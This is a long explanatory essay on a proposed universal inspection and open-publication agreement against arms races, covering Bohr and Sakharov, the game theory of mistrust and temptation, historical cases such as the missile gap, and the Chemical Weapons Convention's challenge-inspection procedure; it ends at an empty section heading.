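# Universal inspection and open publication as a safeguard against arms races and weapons proliferation

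## What a universal inspection and publication agreement would be

A universal inspection agreement is a proposed arrangement in which every state gives outsiders the right to inspect and observe any activity on its territory that is not private, and leaves everyone free to publish what they find. The aim is to end the secrecy that hides weapons programmes and leads rival governments to arm against programmes they can only guess at. No such agreement exists, and the idea combines proposals from several people. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for its basic principle between 1944 and 1950, the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov tied disarmament to civil liberties in 1975, and lawyers, arms control specialists and, more recently, AI researchers have proposed other pieces. Some of them would probably have objected to parts of the combined proposal.

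The premise behind universal inspection is less unusual than the scheme itself. Gowan (2025), in a paper published by United Nations University, argues that a lack of robust security transparency can feed mistrust between states, regional arms races and miscalculation, and that there is a strong case for treating multilateral transparency frameworks as global public goods. A government could accept this argument and still keep most of its facilities closed to inspectors, but universal inspection extends the idea almost as far as possible.

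### The four parts

The scheme needs a right of entry, a private sphere exempt from it, freedom to publish, and some consequence for violators.

Inspectors must have a right of entry in every state. In *Random Inspections*, Fischer (2015) compares a partial right to a border search in which the smuggler opens the boot but keeps the glove compartment shut. He wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, to be able to enter any suspected nuclear site without warning, even in countries outside the agency. Fischer understates the powers the IAEA already has, but his principle does not depend on that. A universal agreement would extend the principle from nuclear sites to factories, laboratories, military bases and data centres. Making the agreement universal is difficult because a treaty binds only the states that accept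 it. Either every state joins or the members force their way into the rest, which looks a lot like the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent.

The private sphere, which would be exempt from inspection, covers homes, communications and personal life. Without this exemption, a right to observe everything would give governments a tool for controlling people. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the Danish journalist Matilde Kimer describes the transparency that Soviet leaders announced in the 1980s as a window that slowly became one-way glass, because the Russian state monitors more and more of private life while citizens have less and less right to observe the state. A universal inspection agreement would have to reverse this by letting citizens observe the state while protecting their private lives.

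It is hard to say where the private sphere ends. A bedroom is private and a missile plant is not, but an engineer's messages to her colleagues and a hospital's patient files are harder to classify. The writer David Brin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each considered far more intrusive surveillance than Bohr did. Companies also claim privacy, and Foreign Policy's *End of Secrecy* (1998) counted corporate privacy and national sovereignty among the well-established norms whose defenders want to hide information. The exemption here protects persons, so a firm's trade secrets would need separate protection. Even the most open societies limit transparency, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes, and they value privacy and confidentiality as highly as openness.

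Freedom to publish means that an inspector, an employee or a journalist could make a finding public without punishment. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Banisar quotes in a survey of freedom-of-information laws, already gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders, but it does not include a right to enter a factory. Reformers who want more open government have also proposed much less openness than a universal agreement would require. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Secrecy and the Right to Know* describes a set of international principles whose drafters disclaimed "absolute or radical transparency" and accepted limits for international relations, public order, the state's economic interests, commercial confidentiality and personal privacy. A universal inspection agreement would remove most of those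 limits but keep the one for privacy. It would still need a rule for findings that are themselves dangerous, such as a working weapon design.

Violators would also have to face consequences, which could range from public disgrace and trade sanctions to rearmament by their neighbours or war. If the agreement gave only a right to inspect, a determined government could still build its weapon in full view.

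### How ordinary arms control works

A universal agreement would use nearly all the vocabulary of existing treaties, which are much narrower. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement. It often begins with a declaration, the state's own list of its relevant sites, materials or equipment. An inspectorate, the body that employs inspectors and reports what they find, then checks the list through on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit places inside the state. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which happen at short notice after another party says it suspects a violation. Governments also watch from outside using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other methods of remote collection.

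The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how narrowly negotiators can define inspection rights. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement was intrusive by any earlier standard, but it covered only particular gates and particular missiles, and it did not let the Americans inspect another factory nearby.

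The same researchers studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases and use an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties among many states use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. This is partly because the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528 possible pairs, and nobody could run that many separate inspection arrangements. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A universal agreement would therefore almost certainly need its own inspectorate, whatever else it left to citizens and journalists.

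The rules protecting national technical means, such as satellites, show how limited openness is in ordinary treaties. Some treaties forbid a state to blind another's satellites or to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in two-party treaties. SIPRI adds that states reserve the right to obstruct intelligence gathering on military matters the treaty does not cover. Drafters have begun to copy these clauses for AI. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty contains both prohibitions and encourages the parties to help detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined.

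In ordinary arms control, secrecy is the default and a treaty makes a few exceptions. Peace and Health Blog's *An upside to the end of privacy* (2022) describes more than 35 years of work between Moscow and Washington as an effort to share as little as possible while still building trust. Negotiators agree on the sites or items that inspectors may check. The inspectors report to governments, or to a board of governments, and much of the detail stays confidential. Under a universal agreement, the host would have to justify any refusal of access, and the inspectors' reports would be public.

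Public reporting matters because governments do not always want to act on what they know. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. A state can prevent such an inspection by staying silent for diplomatic reasons, but a published photograph is harder to suppress.

The argument for inspecting far more than weapons plants rests largely on dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and military uses. The nerve agent sarin, an example from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of AI chips can be used to train both medical models and cyberweapons. If dangerous work can go on inside an ordinary-looking building, inspectors who visit only declared weapons sites will miss it. The drawback of broader inspection is that inspectors must judge what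 a building is for, which is much harder than counting missiles.

### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government then told him about the American-British project to build an atomic bomb. He expected an arms race after the war and spent years trying to persuade statesmen to prevent it. His *Open Letter to the United Nations*, dated 9 June 1950, quotes at length from three memoranda he wrote during those years, and the idea develops from one to the next.

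In a memorandum of 3 July 1944 for President Roosevelt, Bohr argued that nations could prevent a secret competition only by exchanging information and being open about their industry, including military preparations. He thought no government would concede so much without a guarantee of common security in return. The negotiation would also test the partners' sincerity, which they could judge only once each had said what it would give up. Bohr thought the side with the lead should make the first move.

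Bohr came closest to describing how such an agreement would work in his memorandum of 24 March 1945. He wrote that safety against secret preparations would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of "every major technical enterprise", both in civilian industry and in the armed forces. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would follow new technical developments and recommend changes to the controls. Bohr was confident that this could work, provided a right of supervision was guaranteed, because producing the active materials for a bomb takes such distinctive effort. His confidence rested on the physics of uranium and plutonium, so it does not automatically extend to germs or computer programs. In 1950 he warned that medical science had also created means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale, but he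 gave no method for controlling them.

Bohr addressed his third memorandum, dated 17 May 1948, to the American Secretary of State, George Marshall. By then, United Nations talks on atomic energy had stalled, and so had the American Baruch Plan. Bohr had earlier treated openness as a term of the control agreement. He now argued that it had to come before any agreement, and he widened its scope from technical enterprises to information "of any kind desired" about conditions in each country. He argued that an American offer would do good even if Moscow refused it, because refusing would amount to confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause. That seems too quick, since a government might refuse simply to keep its enemies from learning where it is militarily weak.

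In his 1950 letter, Bohr described an "open world" in which every country's social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, would be common knowledge. He admitted that this would demand more of closed societies than of open ones, and asked other countries to help the closed ones adjust. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) reports that he objected to the 1950 Stockholm appeal to abolish nuclear weapons because he insisted that any approach had to start with a full exchange of information, and that he declined to sign the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto for the same reason.

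Bohr pursued openness mostly in private, and his efforts went badly. On 16 May 1944 he met Churchill, who by Aaserud's account barely let him explain himself. Roosevelt was encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians, and Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was built, thought the two leaders had misunderstood the proposal. In lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form in December 1964, he said Bohr wanted an early, confidential approach to Stalin about the need for an open world, followed by a public explanation if that succeeded. The leaders, he said, believed Bohr wanted to tell the whole world about the bomb. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave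 hope the approach would have succeeded.

Oppenheimer's lectures also describe an exemption for private life, which Bohr's letter lacks. According to him, Bohr thought that people need privacy because they have to make mistakes and correct them as they learn, but that in principle everything that might threaten the security of the world would have to be open to the world. This account is second-hand and dates from after Bohr's death in 1962, but Oppenheimer knew Bohr and had worked on the same problem.

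The rule Oppenheimer describes is narrower than a universal inspection agreement because it opens only what is dangerous. A universal agreement opens everything that is not private, including a bakery's accounts, which could stay closed under the narrower rule. The narrower rule is easier to tolerate, but somebody has to decide which places are dangerous before anyone has looked inside them, and the host government knows the most and has the strongest reason to lie. The more dual-use technology there is, the more places the narrow rule has to cover, and the closer it comes to the universal one.

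### Sakharov's condition

Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known dissident. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) said that disarmament and international confidence were inconceivable without an open society. He said such a society needs freedom of information and conscience, and the rights to publish, to travel and to choose one's country.

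Bohr had asked governments to be open with one another, while Sakharov demanded that they let their own citizens speak, and he connected this to inspection. He wanted "international inspection groups" to help carry out control measures, and said that this required greater social openness. He also wanted governments to state their military strength officially, from the number of warheads to the number of people liable for service, before any disarmament agreement. In arms control, such a statement is called a declaration. A United Nations committee would question governments and have the right to binding replies.

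The lecture asserts a link between inspection and free speech but does little to explain it. The reasoning is probably that inspectors visit a site for only a few days, so they need to hear from the people who work there all year and know the most about it. In the Soviet Union of 1975, the authorities persecuted citizens merely for passing banned literature to a few acquaintances, and inspectors in a country like that have to work without these witnesses.

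Sakharov's "inconceivable" was probably too strong. At the 2025 Copenhagen conference, the American physicist Frank von Hippel described visits that Soviet officials allowed between 1986 and 1989. American seismologists monitored the main nuclear test site from inside the country, other visitors saw a closed plutonium reactor in the secret city of Ozersk, and American and Soviet teams measured radiation from a real warhead aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. These visits took place under one-party rule, but while Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening censorship, so they fit a milder version of Sakharov's claim, in which site visits and free expression make each other easier. Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right about openness and trust. He took part in all but one of these initiatives, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

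A legal draft combining inspection with protection of speech probably predates Sakharov's lecture. An essay by the physicist Joseph Rotblat, on the Los Alamos Study Group's website, quotes a disarmament annex, most likely the one that the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted around 1960. Under the annex, anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a United Nations Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informers and granting asylum to them and their families, and no nation could penalise a person or organisation for supplying information. The quoted clauses fall slightly short of the universal scheme because they protect people who inform the inspectorate but don't mention those who go to a newspaper.

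More recent proposals tend to open one field at a time. The political scientist Ole Wæver argued at the Copenhagen conference that nobody can settle in advance whether openness makes a rapidly changing technology safer, and that each field needs its own analysis. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would open AI research but keep the trained models under heavy guard.

### From access to response

The scheme can stop a weapons programme only if somebody gets access to the activity, detects that it breaks the rules, and publishes the finding, and other states then respond. A violator needs only one of these four steps to fail. It can keep inspectors out, admit them but disguise the work, frighten witnesses, or count on foreign governments to do nothing. As a hypothetical example, if each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about 41% of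 the time.

The Krasnoyarsk radar in Siberia illustrates all four. Its location and orientation violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and American satellites detected it years before anyone visited. Then, in one of the openings that von Hippel describes, Soviet officials let a group of American scientists, members of Congress and journalists inspect the unfinished building. He credits the visit with setting the stage for the radar's dismantlement. However, the Soviets had chosen to allow the inspection, and a half-built radar the size of a large building is among the easiest violations to detect.

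Prevention also requires that access, detection, publication and response together take less than the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from starting a breach to having a usable weapon or a decisive lead. The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar could run for years because the radar threatened nobody while it was unfinished. A state that needed only a few weeks to finish a bomb would leave other governments almost no time to agree on a response, even if the inspectors published on the day they arrived.

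## Why openness can stop an arms race, and when it cannot

Governments arm against each other out of mistrust, temptation, or both. A mistrustful government would gladly forgo weapons if it knew its rival was doing the same, but it can't see into the rival's factories and fears the worst. A tempted government wants to be the only one armed, and would build weapons even if it could see that its rival was building none. Openness can remove mistrust but does not directly reduce temptation, though it may give the rival enough warning to deny the tempted government its advantage.

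### When the problem is mistrust

Suppose a government must choose between restraint and arming without knowing what its rival is doing. It gets R if both restrain themselves, T if it alone arms, P if both arm, and S if it alone restrains itself. (The letters come from game theory, where they stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff.) Let q be the probability that the rival is secretly arming. On average, restraint is worth (1 − q)R + qS and arming is worth (1 − q)T + qP. If R is larger than T and P is larger than S, restraint pays as long as

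q ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here R − T is what the government gains by showing restraint towards an honest rival, and P − S is what it loses by showing restraint towards a cheat.

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. A government that sees a 40% chance that its rival is secretly arming expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms, even though mutual restraint is the outcome it likes best. If the rival makes the same calculation, both arm and each gets 2 instead of 4.

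Inspection helps by lowering q. Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme half the time if one existed, and never raise a false alarm. If they look and find nothing, the 40% suspicion falls to 25%. Restraint is now worth 3 and arming 2.75, so the government holds back. In this example, even inspectors who caught only one secret programme in four would bring the suspicion down to the threshold. Inspection has a second benefit if the rival was also arming out of fear, because a government that can show it has stopped arming gives the rival less to fear.

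Inspectors have to catch a larger share of secret programmes when being the only unarmed state would be a disaster. If S is −10 instead of 0, the threshold drops from 33% to about 8%, and inspectors would have to catch seven out of eight secret programmes. Inspecting only declared sites would barely lower q, because a secret programme would probably be somewhere else.

In practice nobody knows q, and governments argue about how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about tolerable doubt, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

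Some people see the competition over AI as a problem of this kind. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause. They call this an assurance dilemma and think better verification could solve it. They may be right, but a government that just wanted to win would give the same answer.

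Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about why a race to build artificial general intelligence is dangerous. According to the editors' introduction to the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is the racing itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Openness would address the main danger Kreps describes, but competitors could still cut corners even if they saw each other's work clearly.

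### When the problem is temptation

If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same, a government that is certain its rival is unarmed gets 4 from restraint and 5 from arming, so it arms. No value of q changes this, and reassurance will not help because the government was not worried to begin with.

Openness can still help if the rival sees the build-up early enough to arm before the lead matters. The government that broke the agreement then ends up with 2, the payoff when both are armed, instead of the 4 it would have had by keeping the agreement. This requires a rival able and willing to respond in time, and sometimes a penalty in addition to the rival's rearmament.

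The time available can also shrink while everyone keeps the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both gain from the pause but are tempted to advance in secret. Both also keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret effort moves faster the later it starts. In the paper's main example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later.

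The less time the two countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need, and at some point the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. If the follower matched the leader's computing power, its catch-up time at the start would fall from 12 months to 4.4, so an agreement is hardest to sustain between closely matched rivals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which on these figures would need much cheaper monitoring or much stronger reasons to cooperate.

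Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and several inputs come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the number of months. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and omits the harm inspectors could do by learning too much, the drawback of monitoring that has mattered most in the history of arms control.

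### The transparency–security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely accept inspections because inspectors who can confirm the absence of forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the place they are inspecting. This would explain why agreements are rare even though both sides should prefer one, since two states that arm against each other usually end up in much the same relative position as before, only poorer. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect.

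In their model one state may arm and the other may monitor it. The monitoring state offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws them if it catches the other arming. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspectors can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, which is its share of the joint gain from a deal (G). It loses that share if the monitoring state detects the arming, with probability τ in each period, or if the arming succeeds and the new weapon appears, with probability λ. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the payoff from being armed (W) compared with the payoff from punishment (V), weighted by the chance of success, minus the cost of arming (k). The factor δ discounts the future.

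The states need no inspectors if satellites and spies make τ large enough. Otherwise, the state that might arm can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but this also improves the other side's prospects in a war. Openness therefore has a minimum, below which that state gains by cheating, and a maximum, above which the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection can sustain the deal, and the states go on arming.

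Coe and Vaynman show that if being monitored did not make a state less secure, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation. They argue that with perfect monitoring, a breach would leave the monitoring state no worse off militarily than if there had been no agreement, because it would see the arming begin and respond as fast as it otherwise would have. This seems too optimistic for fast-moving technologies. Their model assumes that a state can arm only a little in each short period, and a state that has kept an agreement for ten years may have closed the factories it would need to respond.

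The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Inspection must be more intrusive when weapons are small, quick to produce, or similar to civilian goods. It does more damage when the same buildings hold other secrets. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, loses little by admitting inspectors because outsiders already know most of what they would find. A country whose army owns the factories and whose government hides the state of the economy has much more to lose.

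Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors away from his bodyguards even when he had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

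Between the world wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would find that Britain's stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers reached no general agreement on land or air forces, but they did agree to limit large warships, which they could count without inspectors.

During the Cold War, satellites replaced some inspections on the ground. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' strategic weapons, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials decided they didn't want inspectors in their own production facilities either. By the time of the 1972 SALT I agreement, satellites could count missile silos, and the negotiators limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman add in their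 appendix that the 1964 freeze would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers, which is a second explanation for its failure, unrelated to secrecy.

The closest either superpower came to universal inspection was an American proposal in the early 1980s for "anytime anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. Moscow rejected it as espionage. American policymakers themselves eventually concluded that they could not accept it either, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed much narrower access.

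There is strong evidence that the trade-off exists and worries governments, including captured recordings of Saddam discussing it with his officials and British cabinet papers. It is less clear how much arming the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much spending milder security risks would have prevented. The Soviet evidence is thin because few internal discussions are available. Public positions are a poor substitute, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections it did not want, expecting Moscow to refuse. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can itself make an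 agreement possible.

### The same trade-off in AI

Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips each country has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. That information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national security work.

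Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A host that fears espionage restricts the data it shares, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of espionage. Better AI could make this worse by helping analysts extract more secrets from records that looked harmless when the host released them. In the Cold War, better satellite sensors made agreements easier, but the satellites didn't depend on the host's cooperation. Daley argues from historical analogy rather than from trials of any monitoring system, so he identifies a risk but doesn't measure it.

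In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so intermingled that monitoring would require access to both military and economic secrets. Daley thinks large training runs are visible enough to allow some monitoring, at least for now. But he assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. A country in the lead that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no reason to sign, which is the problem of temptation again.

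### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957–1961 is probably the best historical example of fear caused by secrecy. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies knew that the Soviets had a missile programme but had little idea how large it was. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in 1960 the CIA projected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force projected 200 and the Army and Navy 50. The projections for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700.

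These numbers mattered because one of the Soviet programmes that analysts considered plausible in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* would have produced enough missiles by about mid-1961 to cripple most American bomber bases in a first salvo.

The agencies then quickly lowered their estimates. They had estimated 50–100 launchers for mid-1961, but a memorandum of 6 September 1961, which the State Department has since published, described this as probably too high and reported views ranging from "a few" to 125. On 21 September the agencies put Soviet strength at 10–25 launchers, in an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The CIA's 1960 projection had been six to fifteen times too high.

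The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* gives most of the credit to photographs from aircraft and satellites, although an internal CIA history (1975) also credits agents and intercepted communications. In the model's terms, better evidence removed a mistaken belief about the rival. It did so without inspectors, while the Soviet government was doing all it could to keep the numbers secret.

The arms race continued anyway. By October 1963 the Soviets had 105–120 operational ICBM launchers, according to the estimate published by the State Department, and the United States kept building until it had 1,054 ICBMs in 1967. In March 1963 American analysts judged in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* that the Soviets were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". The photographs had shown Washington that it was ahead, but they gave Moscow no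 reason to accept being behind and Washington no reason to give up its lead.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany had a naval arms race despite building their battleships largely in the open, which suggests that secrecy is not the main cause of arms races. From 1898 the German parliament passed a series of navy laws that publicly stated how many battleships the country would build. The British Parliament debated its own naval budgets in public. Battleships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. Coe and Vaynman report that when British, American and French officials considered the matter after the First World War, they agreed that nobody could build a large warship without others finding out.

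The two countries raced anyway. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted a fleet strong enough to deter Britain from fighting Germany. Britain depended on imported food and was determined to keep its lead at sea. Each government understood the other's aims reasonably well and objected to them. When they negotiated in 1912, Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war in return for a slower German programme, and Britain refused.

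Mistrust worsened the naval race between Britain and Germany for a while. In 1909 the British government feared that German yards were secretly building ahead of the published schedule, and Parliament paid for eight large warships instead of the four the government had first planned. The fear proved exaggerated. Britain suggested that naval attachés visit the yards to check progress, but the two governments never completed the arrangement. Inspections might well have saved Britain the cost of some of those ships, but they would not have settled which country would have the stronger navy.

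Openness did give Britain time to respond. Britain outbuilt Germany and kept its lead, and by 1913 the German government was putting more of its money into the army. The naval competition eased because Germany was losing, but by then both countries had spent enormous sums.

The history of battleship limits doesn't fit easily with Coe and Vaynman's argument that states will reach a deal without inspectors whenever they can monitor one another well enough from outside. Battleships were just as visible before 1914, when there was no agreement, as they were in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited them. The difference was what the governments wanted. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that today, too, both sides have to be open to an agreement before anyone works out how to enforce it. Visibility also didn't preserve the naval treaties in the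 1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

### Would universal openness expose targets to a first strike?

Supporters of a universal agreement could argue that it weakens the trade-off by applying to every state at once. If a country already publishes its budgets, industrial records and military strength, an inspector would reveal little more. Each state would also know as much about its rivals as they knew about it. Niels Bohr, who wanted openness to come before any arms agreement, seems to have hoped for something like this.

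Mutual inspection exposes both states, and the two exposures don't cancel out. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. A deal becomes impossible if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state. The most dangerous move in that model is for one state to learn where the other's forces are, then end inspections on its own territory and attack while the other is still open to inspection. Equal access on paper does not prevent this, and it favours whichever side has more accurate weapons.

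The missile gap shows why a weak state would fear openness. The Soviet Union had only 10–25 launchers in 1961, which left it much more vulnerable to an American first strike than Americans had been led to believe they were to a Soviet one. Publishing the location of every launcher in 1960 would have calmed the American public, but it would also have given the US Air Force a list of targets. According to a 1963 American government paper found by Coe and Vaynman, the main Soviet military objection to inspection was that access to Soviet territory might help the United States locate and destroy Soviet weapons.

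A large nuclear power with submarines at sea can safely be more open than a small one with a few dozen missiles on trucks, but submarines also survive by hiding. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, partly because the defender can use decoys and randomise what it does. An agreement that let anyone photograph a missile truck and post its position would remove much of that protection. Publishing the number of missiles while keeping their current positions secret would be safer, but such a military exemption goes beyond protecting private life, and governments would try to stretch it.

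Countries could also open up in stages. In 1959 the Soviet Union suggested tying the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament, so that inspectors would see most of a country's military sites only when there was little left to attack. This deals with the danger at the start but creates another at the end, because one hidden bomb matters much more when everyone else has none than when each side has a hundred. Inspectors would therefore have to be most reliable just as the last weapons disappeared.

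Open publication also rules out the remedy that Coe and Vaynman consider most complete in principle, a neutral inspectorate that sees everything and reveals only whether the state has complied. They doubt that states would trust such a body, given what happened in Iraq. But even an inspectorate that sometimes leaks protects some secrets, whereas findings that anyone may publish reach every hostile neighbour and armed group as well as the government that asked for the inspection.

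## The right of entry: inspections and overflights

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, contains the broadest right of entry that so many states have ever accepted voluntarily. Any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it, and the host must let the inspectors in. In principle this comes close to universal inspection, although the inspectors may investigate only whether somebody is breaking the ban on chemical weapons. No member has ever requested one of these challenge inspections.

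### A challenge inspection, step by step

The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Only a member government can request an inspection. It must name the site and the suspected breach in a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate. It must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which is difficult if that information came from a spy.

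The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if at least 31 members, three quarters of the whole Council, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The two sides are then likely to argue first about where the site ends. The accuser has drawn a boundary at least ten metres outside any building it wants inspected. The host may propose a different boundary, but it must contain the whole requested area, so the host can keep the inspectors further out at first but cannot exclude a building. The host must bring them to its own boundary within 36 hours of their landing. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later,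 the host's boundary stands, but the host must by then give access inside the original one.

These deadlines add up to 108 hours from landing, or five days including the 12 hours' notice. Inspectors can enter declared chemical plants sooner, about 27 hours after landing. The host therefore has the most time to clean up the kind of site it would have left undeclared.

Exit checks partly make up for the delay. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. They can search outgoing lorries but not people or their private cars. This limit is reasonable for chemical weapons, because a tank of nerve agent is too big for a person to carry out unnoticed, but it would be a serious gap if the inspectors were looking for a flask of bacteria or a computer drive.

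Once inside, the team negotiates with the host over each room under managed access, the rules that let a host shield unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the host to allow as much access as the host's constitutional rules on property and searches permit. If the host keeps a room shut, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening there. The inspectors can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water around the edge of the site. They negotiate over samples from inside, and the host may limit the analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. They may also interview staff, but with a representative of the host government in the room, which probably discourages candour. They must leave after 84 hours unless the host agrees to a longer stay.

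The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version, which assesses how far the host cooperated, goes to every member government, while the detailed evidence stays with the OPCW. A universal inspection agreement would make both the final report and the evidence public.

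Governments have had occasion to use this right. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention for years but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets.

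The protection of a powerful ally explains only some of this reluctance. An inspection that found nothing would help clear a state that the accuser still suspected, and the accused state could request an inspection in return. The OPCW has rehearsed the procedure, including in a trial in the United States in 2001. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. But the first request will look more hostile the longer the right goes unused.

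### From listed sites to whole regions

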